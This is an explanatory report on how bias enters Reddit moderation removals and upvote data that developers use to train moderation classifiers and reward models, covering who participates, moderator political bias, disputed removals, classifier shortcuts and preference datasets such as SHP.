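# Whose norms online moderation encodes: bias in community-moderated data used to define appropriate behaviour

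## How community judgments become training data, and where bias enters

Community-moderated data records which comments an online community's members or volunteer moderators removed, which posts they voted up or down, and how they judged one another's conduct. AI developers use these judgments to teach models what people treat as appropriate, and researchers use them to test whether a model has learned it. The data is attractive partly because hiring people to label millions of comments is expensive, while people on a busy forum make judgments every day without pay. They also know the local customs.

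Reddit is the usual source, since most of what happens there is public. The discussion site had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). It is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators, who can remove content and ban people. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the score, upvotes minus downvotes, helps determine what other readers see.

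Only part of the population uses a given site. Some of those users write comments, and an overlapping group votes or moderates. An archive stores some record of what they did, a developer turns the records into labels, and a model learns to reproduce the labels. People do not drop out of this process at random, so the data is skewed as well as smaller. The result is representation bias, a systematic gap between the people whose judgments are in the data and the people a developer assumes it represents.

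### Who drops out on the way

About a quarter of American adults use Reddit. The share was 26% in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), up from 18% in 2021. It was 25% in Pew's survey of January to June 2026, a change within the margin of error. In the 2026 survey, 40% of adults under 30 used the site, against 6% of those aged 65 and over. Use was also higher among college graduates than among people with a high school education or less (36% against 12%), and among Democrats and Democratic leaners than among Republicans and Republican leaners (32% against 20%). Men were slightly more likely than women to use it (27% against 23%). Both surveys counted anyone who ever uses the site, and neither covered users outside the United States.

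Many people who use Reddit do not judge anything on it. Visitors who have not logged in can read posts but cannot write or comment, as Sherwood News noted when logged-in users made up about 48% of the daily total. The audience can therefore grow or shrink a good deal while the judgment pool, the set of people whose decisions supply the labels, stays much the same. Rijo reports that in October 2026 Reddit warned its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage as search engines send it fewer visitors, but many of the visitors it would lose never had a vote.

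Among people who do comment, a minority does most of the writing. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted every Reddit comment from 2021, month by month. In a typical month, roughly 10 million people commented. About half of them commented once, and the most active 20% wrote 84% of the comments. Concentration also grew with the size of the subreddit. If U people comment in a subreddit in a month, they write roughly U + 0.33 × U^1.27 comments in total, or about 3 each when U is a thousand and 15 each when U is a million. The extra comments come disproportionately from a core of heavy users. This pattern disappeared in a simulation that reassigned users to subreddits at random, which suggests that large subreddits don't merely catch more of the rare compulsive commenters. Something about large communities,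 which supply the most text, seems to cause the concentration.

Even these figures make participation on the site look broader than it is, because they leave out everyone who never comments. *Disproportionate Voices*, a 2025 study of news comment sections, notes the same limitation in its own data, citing the rule of thumb that around 90% of users read without contributing.

Silent users are hard to study because they leave no trace. To include them, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits. Participants were invited to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks and were surveyed before, during and after. Only 331 wrote a comment. No demographic trait significantly predicted who stayed silent, but people who found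 the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing. Among those who did comment, however, the people who perceived the most toxicity wrote the most. Men and the politically interested also wrote more. Paying participants $2 for each day on which they commented narrowed the participation gap somewhat, while reminders to stay civil had no detectable effect.

Oswald and colleagues suggest that the heaviest commenters may be people who are less sensitive to toxicity. That would be a problem for anyone using a forum to learn what counts as offensive, because the people most bothered by hostility would be the most likely to stop contributing. The experiment is only suggestive for moderation data, however, because it measured comments rather than votes or removals, and its mostly liberal participants were discussing politics.

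People's opinions also affect whether they speak up. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political subreddits about topics that members agreed were fit for discussion there. Participants who believed they held the minority view stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and participants were also less likely to upvote posts expressing such views. On r/politics, a large forum for American political news, 74.4% of the shared content leaned liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Self-silencing may not explain all of that gap, since some members may care less about posting. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the shared links would learn from content that leans more liberal than the community does.

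Voting takes less effort than writing, yet it seems to be at least as concentrated. *Cura* (2023), a study of automated curation, used voting histories in which the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. The users in this dataset had chosen to make their votes public, so they may not be typical. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), which followed 309 Reddit users for a year, found that about half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. Participants cast 73% of their votes on posts without first viewing the content, so many upvotes are reactions to a headline. Volunteer moderators decide what to remove, and *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) notes that their published demographics lean heavily male.

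Little of this is visible in the stored data. The archive that Machado and colleagues used keeps each comment's text, time, author's username and vote totals. The totals do not identify the voters, and a Reddit username need not reveal anything about its owner. A developer who downloads a million scored comments cannot directly tell how old the voters were, where they lived, or whether the same few thousand people cast most of the votes.

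### From stored records to a trained model

The next step depends on the kind of model. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one for moderation, a developer gathers comments labelled "removed" or "kept" and adjusts the program until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new comment belongs with the removed ones. The developer chooses a cutoff, and comments that score above it are removed.

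Votes suit a different design based on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. On Reddit, these can be two replies to the same post, with the higher-scoring reply counted as better. From many such pairs, a developer can train a reward model, which gives each response a number to predict which one people prefer. In the standard formulation, if two responses receive the numbers r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the pairs. The developer then uses the reward model to steer a language model towards responses that receive high numbers. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs (Gerard and Volkova, 2026, *Density-Guided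 Response Optimization*).

Neither design has a step that brings back the people who dropped out earlier. A classifier that reproduced its labels perfectly would reproduce the judgment pool's standards, including any skew. Ordinary testing will not catch the problem. Developers usually test the model on data they set aside, but the same pool labelled that data, so a biased model can score highly.

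### What a community approves and what people ought to do

A descriptive norm is what a group in fact does, accepts or approves, while a normative claim is about what people ought to do. If members of a forum regularly upvote sarcastic replies, their approval is a descriptive norm. Upvotes alone, however many, cannot establish that sarcasm is an appropriate way to answer strangers. That normative claim needs a further premise, such as that members are entitled to set the tone in their own forum. Gerard and Volkova, who propose training models on what communities accept, treat acceptance as descriptive evidence. They warn against reading it as endorsement or consent, and add that it reflects the values of those "most able or willing to participate".

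Better sampling can improve whom the data represents, but it can't determine whether those people's approval is the right standard or for whom the model will decide. If a developer obtained an honest vote from every member of r/politics, the data would represent the subreddit, but whether its members' approval should settle anything would remain an open question. Zhao and colleagues accept that some minority opinions, such as hate speech, may be undesirable to represent even where part of the population holds them. Conversely, a handful of physicians is a poor sample of the people who visit a medical forum, but their judgment may be the better standard for removing dangerous advice.

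The right standard also depends on where the model will be used. Gerard and Volkova give the example of a question about weight loss, which calls for one kind of reply in a medical advice forum and another in a peer support group. Training a tool on a subreddit's past moderation decisions is reasonable if the tool helps that subreddit's moderators apply their own rules, although the members who fell silent might object. The justification is much weaker if a developer uses the tool on another site or trains a general assistant on the same decisions, because this applies the subreddit's norms to people who never joined it and had no say in its rules.

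### Who counts, how to measure, how to combine

Developers who turn community judgments into training data face choices that Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, described in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Baum examined proposals to have an AI act on society's aggregate ethical views and argued that they have a weak normative basis, because society has no single aggregate view. A designer has to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), and different decisions can produce different machines.

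Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly. Training a model on Reddit votes involves choices about whose values count and how to measure them, even if the developer doesn't intend to capture the ethics of society. By default, the values that count are those of people who had an account and used it. These values are measured through the site's buttons, although an upvote can express agreement, amusement or thanks. The defaults are also open to abuse. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate the aggregate to bias the AI systems built on it.

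Of these choices, aggregation can enlarge an existing skew the most. Suppose 30% of group A and 80% of group B would remove a comment, and one judge picked at random from the pool decides. If the pool is 80% A and 20% B, the probability of removal is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the pool is balanced, it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The skewed pool lowers the chance of removal by 15 percentage points, a modest but meaningful difference.

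Now let a majority decide, with each judge drawn independently from the same pool.

| Number of judges | Chance of removal, pool 80% A | Chance of removal, balanced pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% |
| 101 | 2% | 84% |
| 1,001 | practically 0% | 99.9% |

As more people vote, chance matters less, and the result comes to depend only on whether the pool's average inclination to remove is above or below one half. With a large enough vote, a comment with an average of 0.40 is always kept and one with an average of 0.55 is always removed. In this example, the average is exactly one half when the pool is 60% A. A large enough vote therefore always removes the comment if the pool is 59% A and always keeps it if the pool is 61% A, though the two pools are almost identical.

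A majority vote does not enlarge every skew. Pools that are 65% and 95% A would both keep the comment, so the difference in composition does not affect the label. Most of group B wants the comment removed in either case, but the label does not record their disagreement. A single randomly chosen judge would sometimes have sided with them. Real voters also influence one another, which the calculation leaves out. Oswald and colleagues cite earlier research in which popularity depended heavily on chance differences at the start.

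Chen and Lee compare single judges with majorities in their simulations of moderator teams, but collecting labels without majority votes does not by itself remove the problem. Suppose a subreddit's moderators, 80% of them from group A, each decide alone, and over the years they remove about 40% of thousands of similar comments. A well-trained classifier will then give the next such comment a score of about 0.40, which accurately reflects the moderators' behaviour. If the developer has set the cutoff for removal at 0.5, the classifier will keep all such comments.

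## Comments removed by Reddit moderators

Comments are often removed from Reddit without someone who knows the community reading them and deciding that they don't belong. Many subreddits run AutoModerator, a program that moderators configure to catch certain users, websites or words. Some moderators let its removals stand, while others use it to pick out comments for review. Reddit's own staff can also remove comments, and readers can report them to the moderators. Reddit has site-wide policies, and subreddits can add their own rules, but *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found about half of subreddits had no explicit rules.

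In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits that publish their moderators' actions. Bots made 44% of the 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content. One filter that enforced a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" matched "tren". Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because someone was reviewing the whole thread, so the decision may not have been prompted by anything in the comment itself. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason that the researchers could interpret.

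The people who made the other 56% of the decisions are hard to describe because the logs identify them by username, without gender, age or education. Alipour and colleagues had to pick out bots by searching for strings such as "auto" in account names, and they found a starting date for only 465 of the 783 human moderators. Moderators are usually regulars of the community, and Chen and Lee note that their published demographics lean heavily male. A researcher would need a separate survey of moderators to learn whether younger or more educated ones remove different things.

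### Which norms the removals contain

Chandrasekharan and colleagues built a collection of removed comments that other researchers have reused for years. They copied comments as they appeared on Reddit between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked each one again after 24 hours. Reddit replaced a comment's text with "removed" if a moderator, a bot or Reddit's staff had taken it down, and with "deleted" if its author had. The researchers could therefore distinguish removals from deletions and recover the missing text from their own copy.

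They gathered 4.6 million removed comments this way. They dropped about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete those along with the parent comment, and kept only mainly English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removals. That left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits.

The researchers wanted to know whether the moderators of one subreddit would have removed a comment that appeared on another. Sorting the removed comments by topic would mostly have shown what each subreddit is about, because a rule-breaking comment on r/nba is still likely to be about basketball. Instead, they trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 subreddits on its removed comments and an equal number of kept ones, then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments.

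The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with a mean F1 score of 71.4%, compared with about 50% for coin flipping. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged.

To find site-wide norms, the researchers took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. A statistical model sorted these into ten topics, and three people read sample comments from each topic and named the norm they thought the comments broke. To find narrower norms, the researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, which produced six groups and four subreddits that stood alone. The researchers then looked for comments that the classifiers inside a group flagged but most others did not. They discarded 32 of the 100 topics because the readers could not work out what the norm was.

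| Where the norm applied | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 100 subreddits | 8 | Racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links, criticism and abuse of moderators |
| Some groups of subreddits | 21 | Comments that only say thanks, jokes, personal anecdotes, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants |
| Single subreddits | 15 | High-school science on r/askscience, references to films and TV shows on r/AskReddit |

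Moderators agree less than the site-wide list suggests. One of its eight entries is "opposing political views around Donald Trump", and which views count as opposing depends on the subreddit. The moderators of r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton could both contribute to this norm by removing comments from the other candidate's supporters. A model trained on the pooled removals might learn to classify heated talk about Trump as inappropriate, which is not quite the rule either team applied.

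Moderators also have a personal stake in the norm against criticising moderators. Most of the removed comments used to identify it came from members unhappy with how moderators acted, including their lack of transparency and the lack of a formal way to escalate complaints. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call this norm problematic. It describes moderators' behaviour well, but the members who complained presumably did not share it.

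A norm's absence from the site-wide list is equally hard to interpret. A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared in only one group of subreddits: r/videos, r/OldSchoolCool and r/gifs. Moderators elsewhere did not necessarily tolerate such hostility. A classifier can learn norms only from removed comments, so it misses any norm that a subreddit's members have not yet broken. But a developer who used the eight site-wide norms to define bad behaviour would leave this hostility out.

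Each subreddit supplied one classifier and so had one vote on what counted as site-wide, whether it had 19 million subscribers, like r/funny, or 16,000, like r/PurplePillDebate. The largest source of removals was r/The_Donald, with 184,168, or about 6.5% of the total.

Later studies reused these judgments. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lowered the threshold from 96 classifiers to 85 and again reported eight site-wide norms, so the number does not depend on the exact cutoff. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used the removals to train classifiers to find violations of site-wide norms, and crowd workers checked a sample of the flagged comments. It excluded comments that broke only local rules, which is sensible when applying one standard across many communities.

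*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection. By then three of the 100 subreddits no longer existed, including r/The_Donald and r/Incels. Researchers were still training classifiers on decisions that moderators had made nine years earlier, around the 2016 American election.

### Removals of opposing political views

Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan tested whether moderators remove comments because of the politics they express. According to their abstract, which mesazona's *New Analysis* (2024) reproduces, they studied removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users and estimated political leanings from the language of comments and from network analysis. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose political orientation differed from their own.

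Çıtak (2024) reports in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* that the full dataset has more than 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 (staunchly Republican) to 100 (staunchly Democratic), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias was not limited to one side. The work covered over a hundred local subreddits.

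The four-point gap between users and moderators does not measure the bias, because moderators could match their users' average exactly and still remove their opponents' comments, each in their own subreddit. The abstract reports a significant effect without giving its size, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can be significant. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from tone, since people who argue with a hostile audience may write angrier comments, which moderators might remove whatever the commenter's politics. The abstract describes matching similar users to estimate what happens after a removal, but does not mention doing so when estimating bias in the removals.

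Moderation can also affect training data by discouraging people from commenting. Huang and his co-authors found that comment removals had a chilling effect on the affected users' political speech in the same subreddit. In a survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who believed they were in the minority were less likely to share their opinion, relative to other members, where moderators removed more (an interaction of −0.31, p = 0.03). The researchers had expected active moderation to encourage people to speak up. The survey result is only a correlation, and heavy-handed moderators may run the subreddits where minorities already felt unwelcome. Either way, the comments that people hold back are missing from both the removed and the kept comments.

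Experiments can separate politics from tone more cleanly. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes a series of experiments in which participants decided which comments to remove, including cruder and politer versions of the same political position. Participants who identified very strongly with a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those they found more agreeable. Other participants removed about 20% of both. If volunteer moderators of political forums are unusually committed to a cause, their removals will be more biased than an average reader's. That assumption seems plausible, but the experiments do not establish it.

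The best evidence on how real volunteer moderators act when behaviour is held constant comes from a debate group on Ravelry, a knitting site. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues studied 350,376 posts by 3,320 users of the group. Its moderators cross out offending text but leave it readable, so the researchers could see both the moderators' decisions and the original wording. They used the "agree" and "disagree" tags on posts to identify users with minority views. Their statistical model controlled for how much rule-breaking a post contained and how often moderators had recently sanctioned its author.

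Moderators of a debate group on Ravelry were more likely to act against users with minority views, but the effect was small, and the affected users overestimated it. These moderators may not be typical, since the group bars them from taking part in threads they moderate.

Most of the sanctioned users accepted that they had broken a rule but complained that moderators had left similar posts by other people alone. The kept comments carry bias as well. If moderators punish one side's insults and overlook the other's, a classifier is trained on nearly identical posts with opposite labels, and it may learn to distinguish them by their political vocabulary.

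### Two tests of political bias

*Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) found that an apparent political bias in YouTube comment moderation disappeared after controlling for other differences. In a sample of 84,068 comments on 258 videos, comments under right-leaning videos vanished 79% more often between January and June 2018 than comments under left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning videos also had more swearing in their comments and more dislikes, and fact-checkers more often rated them false.

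To account for this, the researchers estimated a propensity score for each comment, which is the probability that it would appear under a right-leaning video given its other characteristics. They then compared each comment with the two closest-scoring comments under videos of the opposite leaning. The gap shrank to 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.16.

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, used the same data to distinguish two definitions of bias. Independence requires the removal rate to be the same for both political leanings:

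Pr(removed | left) = Pr(removed | right)

Separation requires the rates to be equal among items that are alike in every respect that could justify a removal. If J stands for those justifying features, then for every value of J:

Pr(removed | left, J) = Pr(removed | right, J)

| Test | Removed under left-leaning videos | Removed under right-leaning videos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (raw rates) | 2.35% | 4.20% | Fails |
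| Separation (matched comments) | 2.51% | 2.52% | No significant difference |

The tests can give different results. Suppose moderators remove 10% of comments that contain swearing and 1% of all others, regardless of politics. If 20% of comments under left-leaning videos contain swearing, moderators remove 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% of all comments under those videos. If the share under right-leaning videos is 40%, they remove 4.6% of the comments there. Independence fails, even though moderators treated similar comments the same way.

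Separation is the more useful test here, but its result depends on which variables J includes. Jiang and colleagues included dislikes because a disliked video attracts more people who flag comments. But if viewers dislike a video because of its politics, matching on dislikes treats a political reaction as a justification for removal. The researchers also included fact-checkers' verdicts. In simulations, the study's conclusion held if the fact-checkers were slightly biased but changed if they were highly biased.

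Another limitation makes the YouTube result easier to reconcile with Huang's. Jiang and colleagues recorded the leaning of the video, not of the comment, and could not tell whether YouTube, the uploader or the commenter had removed a comment. If owners of left-leaning channels deleted conservative comments and owners of right-leaning channels deleted liberal ones at the same rate, removal rates would match and the data would pass both tests, even though every owner was censoring opponents. Huang and colleagues report this behaviour among Reddit moderators. The YouTube study is good evidence against a general tilt towards the left, but it provides little evidence about whether individual moderators favour their own side.

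The same applies to a later study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election, which Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* describes. Conservatives were more likely to be sanctioned, but they also posted more misinformation, which may explain the difference, as Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* notes. To audit a classifier trained on subreddit removals, a developer would need to know how each comment's political leaning compares with that of the moderators who judged it, because a comparison of left and right across the whole site could miss the problem entirely.

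### Moderators who overrule each other

Removals would be noisy labels even if moderators had no political leanings. Alipour and colleagues count a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on the same item. These cases make up 13.5% of all logged actions. Trolling accounts for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, probably because whether a comment is trolling depends on what the writer meant.

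Many disputes are humans correcting bots, though the paper's figures on how many are hard to reconcile. It reports that 46% of disputed actions came from cases involving at least one bot, but also that a bot acted first and a human last in 87% of disputed sequences. In 93% of those sequences, the bot removed something and a human then approved it. When one human overruled another, the one who overruled had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average.

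All 24 subreddits volunteered to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial, so one in seven may be too high for Reddit as a whole. But the absence of a dispute does not mean that moderators agreed, because in many cases a second moderator may not have reviewed the decision.

None of this is visible in a dataset like the one Chandrasekharan and colleagues built, which records whether a comment was still up after 24 hours. If a bot removed a comment by mistake and nobody had restored it by then, the mistake counts as evidence of a norm. The researchers could not separate automated removals from human ones. They dropped replies to removed comments as a precaution, but this would not catch top-level comments that moderators removed along with a whole thread.

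Language models do poorly on the disputed cases. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model, Llama 70B, had an F1 score (averaged over the two answers) of 0.61 on comments where only humans had acted and nobody had disagreed. On disputes between humans it scored 0.51, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. The models did not see the surrounding conversation, which moderators can read, so some apparent inconsistency in the labels may be a response to context that the stored comment lacks.

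### Shortcuts: the word "mod" and the date

A subreddit's written rules are a poor substitute for data on what its moderators remove. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT predicted removals about as well from a subreddit's name alone (F1 of 0.70) as with its official rules (0.68). A smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals reached 0.81. To find out what the trained model had learned, Kim and colleagues built classifiers that could score short phrases and looked at which phrases raised the predicted chance of removal. On r/Games, "San Francisco" and "Utah" raised it, apparently because moderators there are strict about off-topic comments.

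The word "mod" had a high score in many subreddits. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. The artificial text might have caused this result, so the researchers also checked real comments. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in their data that mentioned "mod".

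That figure needs adjusting because the dataset contained equal numbers of removed and kept comments, while Kim and colleagues put the usual removal rate on Reddit at about 5%. If 90% of the mentions in the dataset are in removed comments, the word is nine times as common among removed comments as among kept ones. With a removal rate of 5%, the chance that moderators remove a comment mentioning "mod" is 9 × 5 / (9 × 5 + 95), or about 32%. This is more than six times the usual rate, but moderators would still keep most comments that mention the word.

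Comments that mention moderators are a small part of what moderators remove. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports that, in a sample of 263,657 removed posts and comments, the average community removed 102 items that did not mention moderators for each one that did. This is compatible with the finding that moderators remove a large share of the comments that mention them. A classifier that flags every mention of moderators could therefore do well on an ordinary test, since few test comments would contain the word, but in use it would suppress complaints about the people whose decisions trained it.

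Balanced training data also causes a broader problem. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 80% of removed comments and 80% of kept ones. If moderators would remove 50 of 1,000 ordinary comments, the classifier flags 40 of those 50, but also 190 of the 950 that moderators would keep.

A classifier could also use clues to a comment's date as a shortcut. The collection that Kim and colleagues reused contained only removed comments, so they had to get kept ones elsewhere. The removed comments dated from May 2016 to March 2017, but the kept ones came from October and November 2016. A comment about Trump's inauguration in January 2017 could therefore appear only among the removed comments, and a classifier could learn to associate the event with breaking the rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had avoided this problem by drawing both kinds of comment from the same stream.

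A narrower range of dates would make the problem worse. If all the kept posts on a humour forum came from one week in June and the removed ones from the whole year, a model could label every Christmas joke "removed" and nearly always be right. Held-out posts would have the same mismatch, so testing on them would not reveal the error. The simplest remedy is to sample kept and removed posts from the same days. Developers can also test for such shortcuts directly. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a large set of human judgments, including removals from writing and humour subreddits, to test whether the features that predicted a judgment reflected information from outside the text, such as the time of day of a post.

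### Moderators who account for power

Moderators of r/AskHistorians remove some comments on principle, even though readers like them. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (Gilbert, 2023) recounts that the forum's libertarian founder began in 2011 with a hands-off approach, which worked while the forum was small and members encouraged one another to write thorough answers. As it grew, readers began to upvote Holocaust denial, denial of the genocide of American Indians, and the Lost Cause, a myth that plays down the role of slavery in the American Civil War. The moderators became strict because votes from people who did not know the subject were undermining the forum's purpose of teaching the public about history.

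Gilbert studied the team in collaboration with its members and examined a disagreement over one decision, two joint efforts against racism on Reddit, and a period of turmoil that affected policy. Gilbert calls the team's approach intersectional moderation. Under this approach, which draws on Black feminist theory, moderators consider how power works between individuals, within a community and through institutions, and whether a decision would reinforce it. A uniform civility rule ignores differences in power. Gilbert cites earlier research in which automated civility filters removed posts calling out racism but left the racist posts up. Moderators who take power into account might keep an angry reply and remove the polite denial it was answering.

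This is a strong case for trusting a small, unrepresentative group over a much larger audience, at least on historical fact. But Gilbert worked with the moderators, so the study is more informative about their intentions than about how the people they removed experienced the decisions.

Their judgment is also hard to infer from the removals. Chandrasekharan and colleagues placed r/AskHistorians in a group of 22 mostly strict subreddits whose moderators also remove jokes, small talk and personal reactions, so Holocaust denial and a harmless pun get the same label. A classifier that flags both may suit r/AskHistorians, but few other forums would want it. A developer who wanted only the judgments about denial would need the moderators' reasons, but Gilbert notes that moderators who explain their removals publicly risk harassment.

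## Upvotes used as human preferences

Removals record what moderators reject, but a developer who wants a model to write good replies also needs examples of what people like, and votes are a readily available source. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky used Reddit votes to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a set of 385,563 preference pairs intended for training reward models and evaluating machine-written text.

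### How two comments become a pair

The researchers chose 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value replies for being helpful. They wanted answers with some objective basis, so they included r/askscience but not r/AskAmericans. Some subreddits supplied far more data than others, with 62,888 pairs from r/AskEngineers and only 3,541 from r/AskHistorians. A cooking forum and a baking forum together supplied about a quarter of the dataset.

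For each subreddit, the researchers began with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts and used Reddit's search function to find similar ones. They kept text posts with a score of at least 10 and took at most 50 comments from each. They left out comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. Each remaining comment needed a score of at least 2. Reddit starts every comment at 1, so upvotes had to outnumber downvotes.

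Early comments collect more votes simply because more people see them. If an early comment outscores a later one, exposure alone could explain the lead. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the later one, since it had won despite the other's head start. (One line of the documentation has this rule backwards, but the explanation and the data fields agree on this version.)

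Suppose someone asks a cooking forum why their bread is so dense, and three people reply.

| Comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Your yeast is probably dead. Test it in warm water. | 9:00 | 90 |
| Life is short. Buy bread. | 10:00 | 12 |
| Let the dough double in size, however long that takes. | 12:00 | 36 |

These comments produce one pair, in which the advice about letting the dough rise is preferred to the joke because it was posted two hours later and still has three times the score. The yeast comment is the most popular answer, but it appears in no pair because it was posted before the other two. In general, the first comment on a post can appear in the dataset only as the worse of two. That seems a reasonable trade-off for removing an obvious bias, although the rule does not equalise exposure completely, since a late comment may arrive just as the post reaches a wider audience.

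The label "worse" is also relative, because both comments in a pair had a positive score and moderators had left both up. A model trained on SHP is therefore trained to compare replies that the community accepted, with few rejected ones among them. For this reason, the Stanford researchers advise against using the dataset to reduce harm. They add that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

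A model trained on all 18 subreddits picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. Models trained on one subreddit did poorly when tested on another with an unrelated topic (cooking and cars, for example).

### From Stack Exchange to chatbots

Developers were using votes this way before SHP. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted to train preference models without paying for huge numbers of human comparisons. They added a step, called preference model pre-training, between ordinary language-model training and the final training on a small set of careful judgments. In this step, the model learned from millions of inexpensive comparison pairs they assembled from public websites.

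| Source | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 5.8 million | The answer with more upvotes, with a bonus if the asker had accepted it |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The thread whose last comment had more upvotes |

For Stack Exchange, the researchers scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 1,000 upvotes scores 10. Answers with five and six upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. This keeps trivial differences out of the data. The method for Reddit was cruder. The comment with more upvotes was treated as the preferred one, with no stated adjustment for posting time. The researchers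 also restricted Reddit to subreddits that they believed had the best data, including r/relationship_advice and r/socialskills, so they applied their own judgment of quality before using anyone's votes. They left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their tests.

The extra step helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from small sets of human judgments. Askell and colleagues got better results when they converted each ranked pair into separate "good" and "bad" examples than when they used the forums' rankings directly. The conversion improved later accuracy by about 5% when the model had only 500 pairs for its final training. They suspected that a model trained on rankings had to unlearn the forum's order before it could learn another. Training on the pairs transferred poorly unless the model was also taught to imitate the better text, perhaps because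 it was otherwise picking up trivial features such as length.

The best-documented large-scale use since then is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team first trained separate models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, using 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five benchmarks. On one benchmark, based on people's choices between chatbot answers, it scored 62.8% and the Reddit model scored 55.1%. The team then dropped Reddit and Quora and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

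Training on more votes made these models steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors, and the largest model also improved at recognising correct mathematics and code. But more data did not help on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicting tastes, such as whether people like long answers. A model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted people's choices between chatbot answers about as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Models therefore seem to learn from these votes mainly how to recognise a competent answer, since votes on proofs probably contain little information about tact.

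The Qwen team then used the resulting model in its internal process for training chatbots on human feedback and reported gains of 4% to 8% on its own tests. It is unclear how much votes contribute to today's chatbots in general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that even the balance between human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Public vote data has kept growing. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, has between 1 and 10 million examples from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Developers have also used votes to select web text for training.

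The more recent *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) used votes to teach a model how to speak to people in crisis. It collected more than 310,000 replies from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum. It treated replies in the top 2% by score as preferred and those in the bottom 15% as rejected, and required a gap of at least 15 points. It also paired the best human replies with the model's own earlier attempts, for a total of 4,390 pairs.

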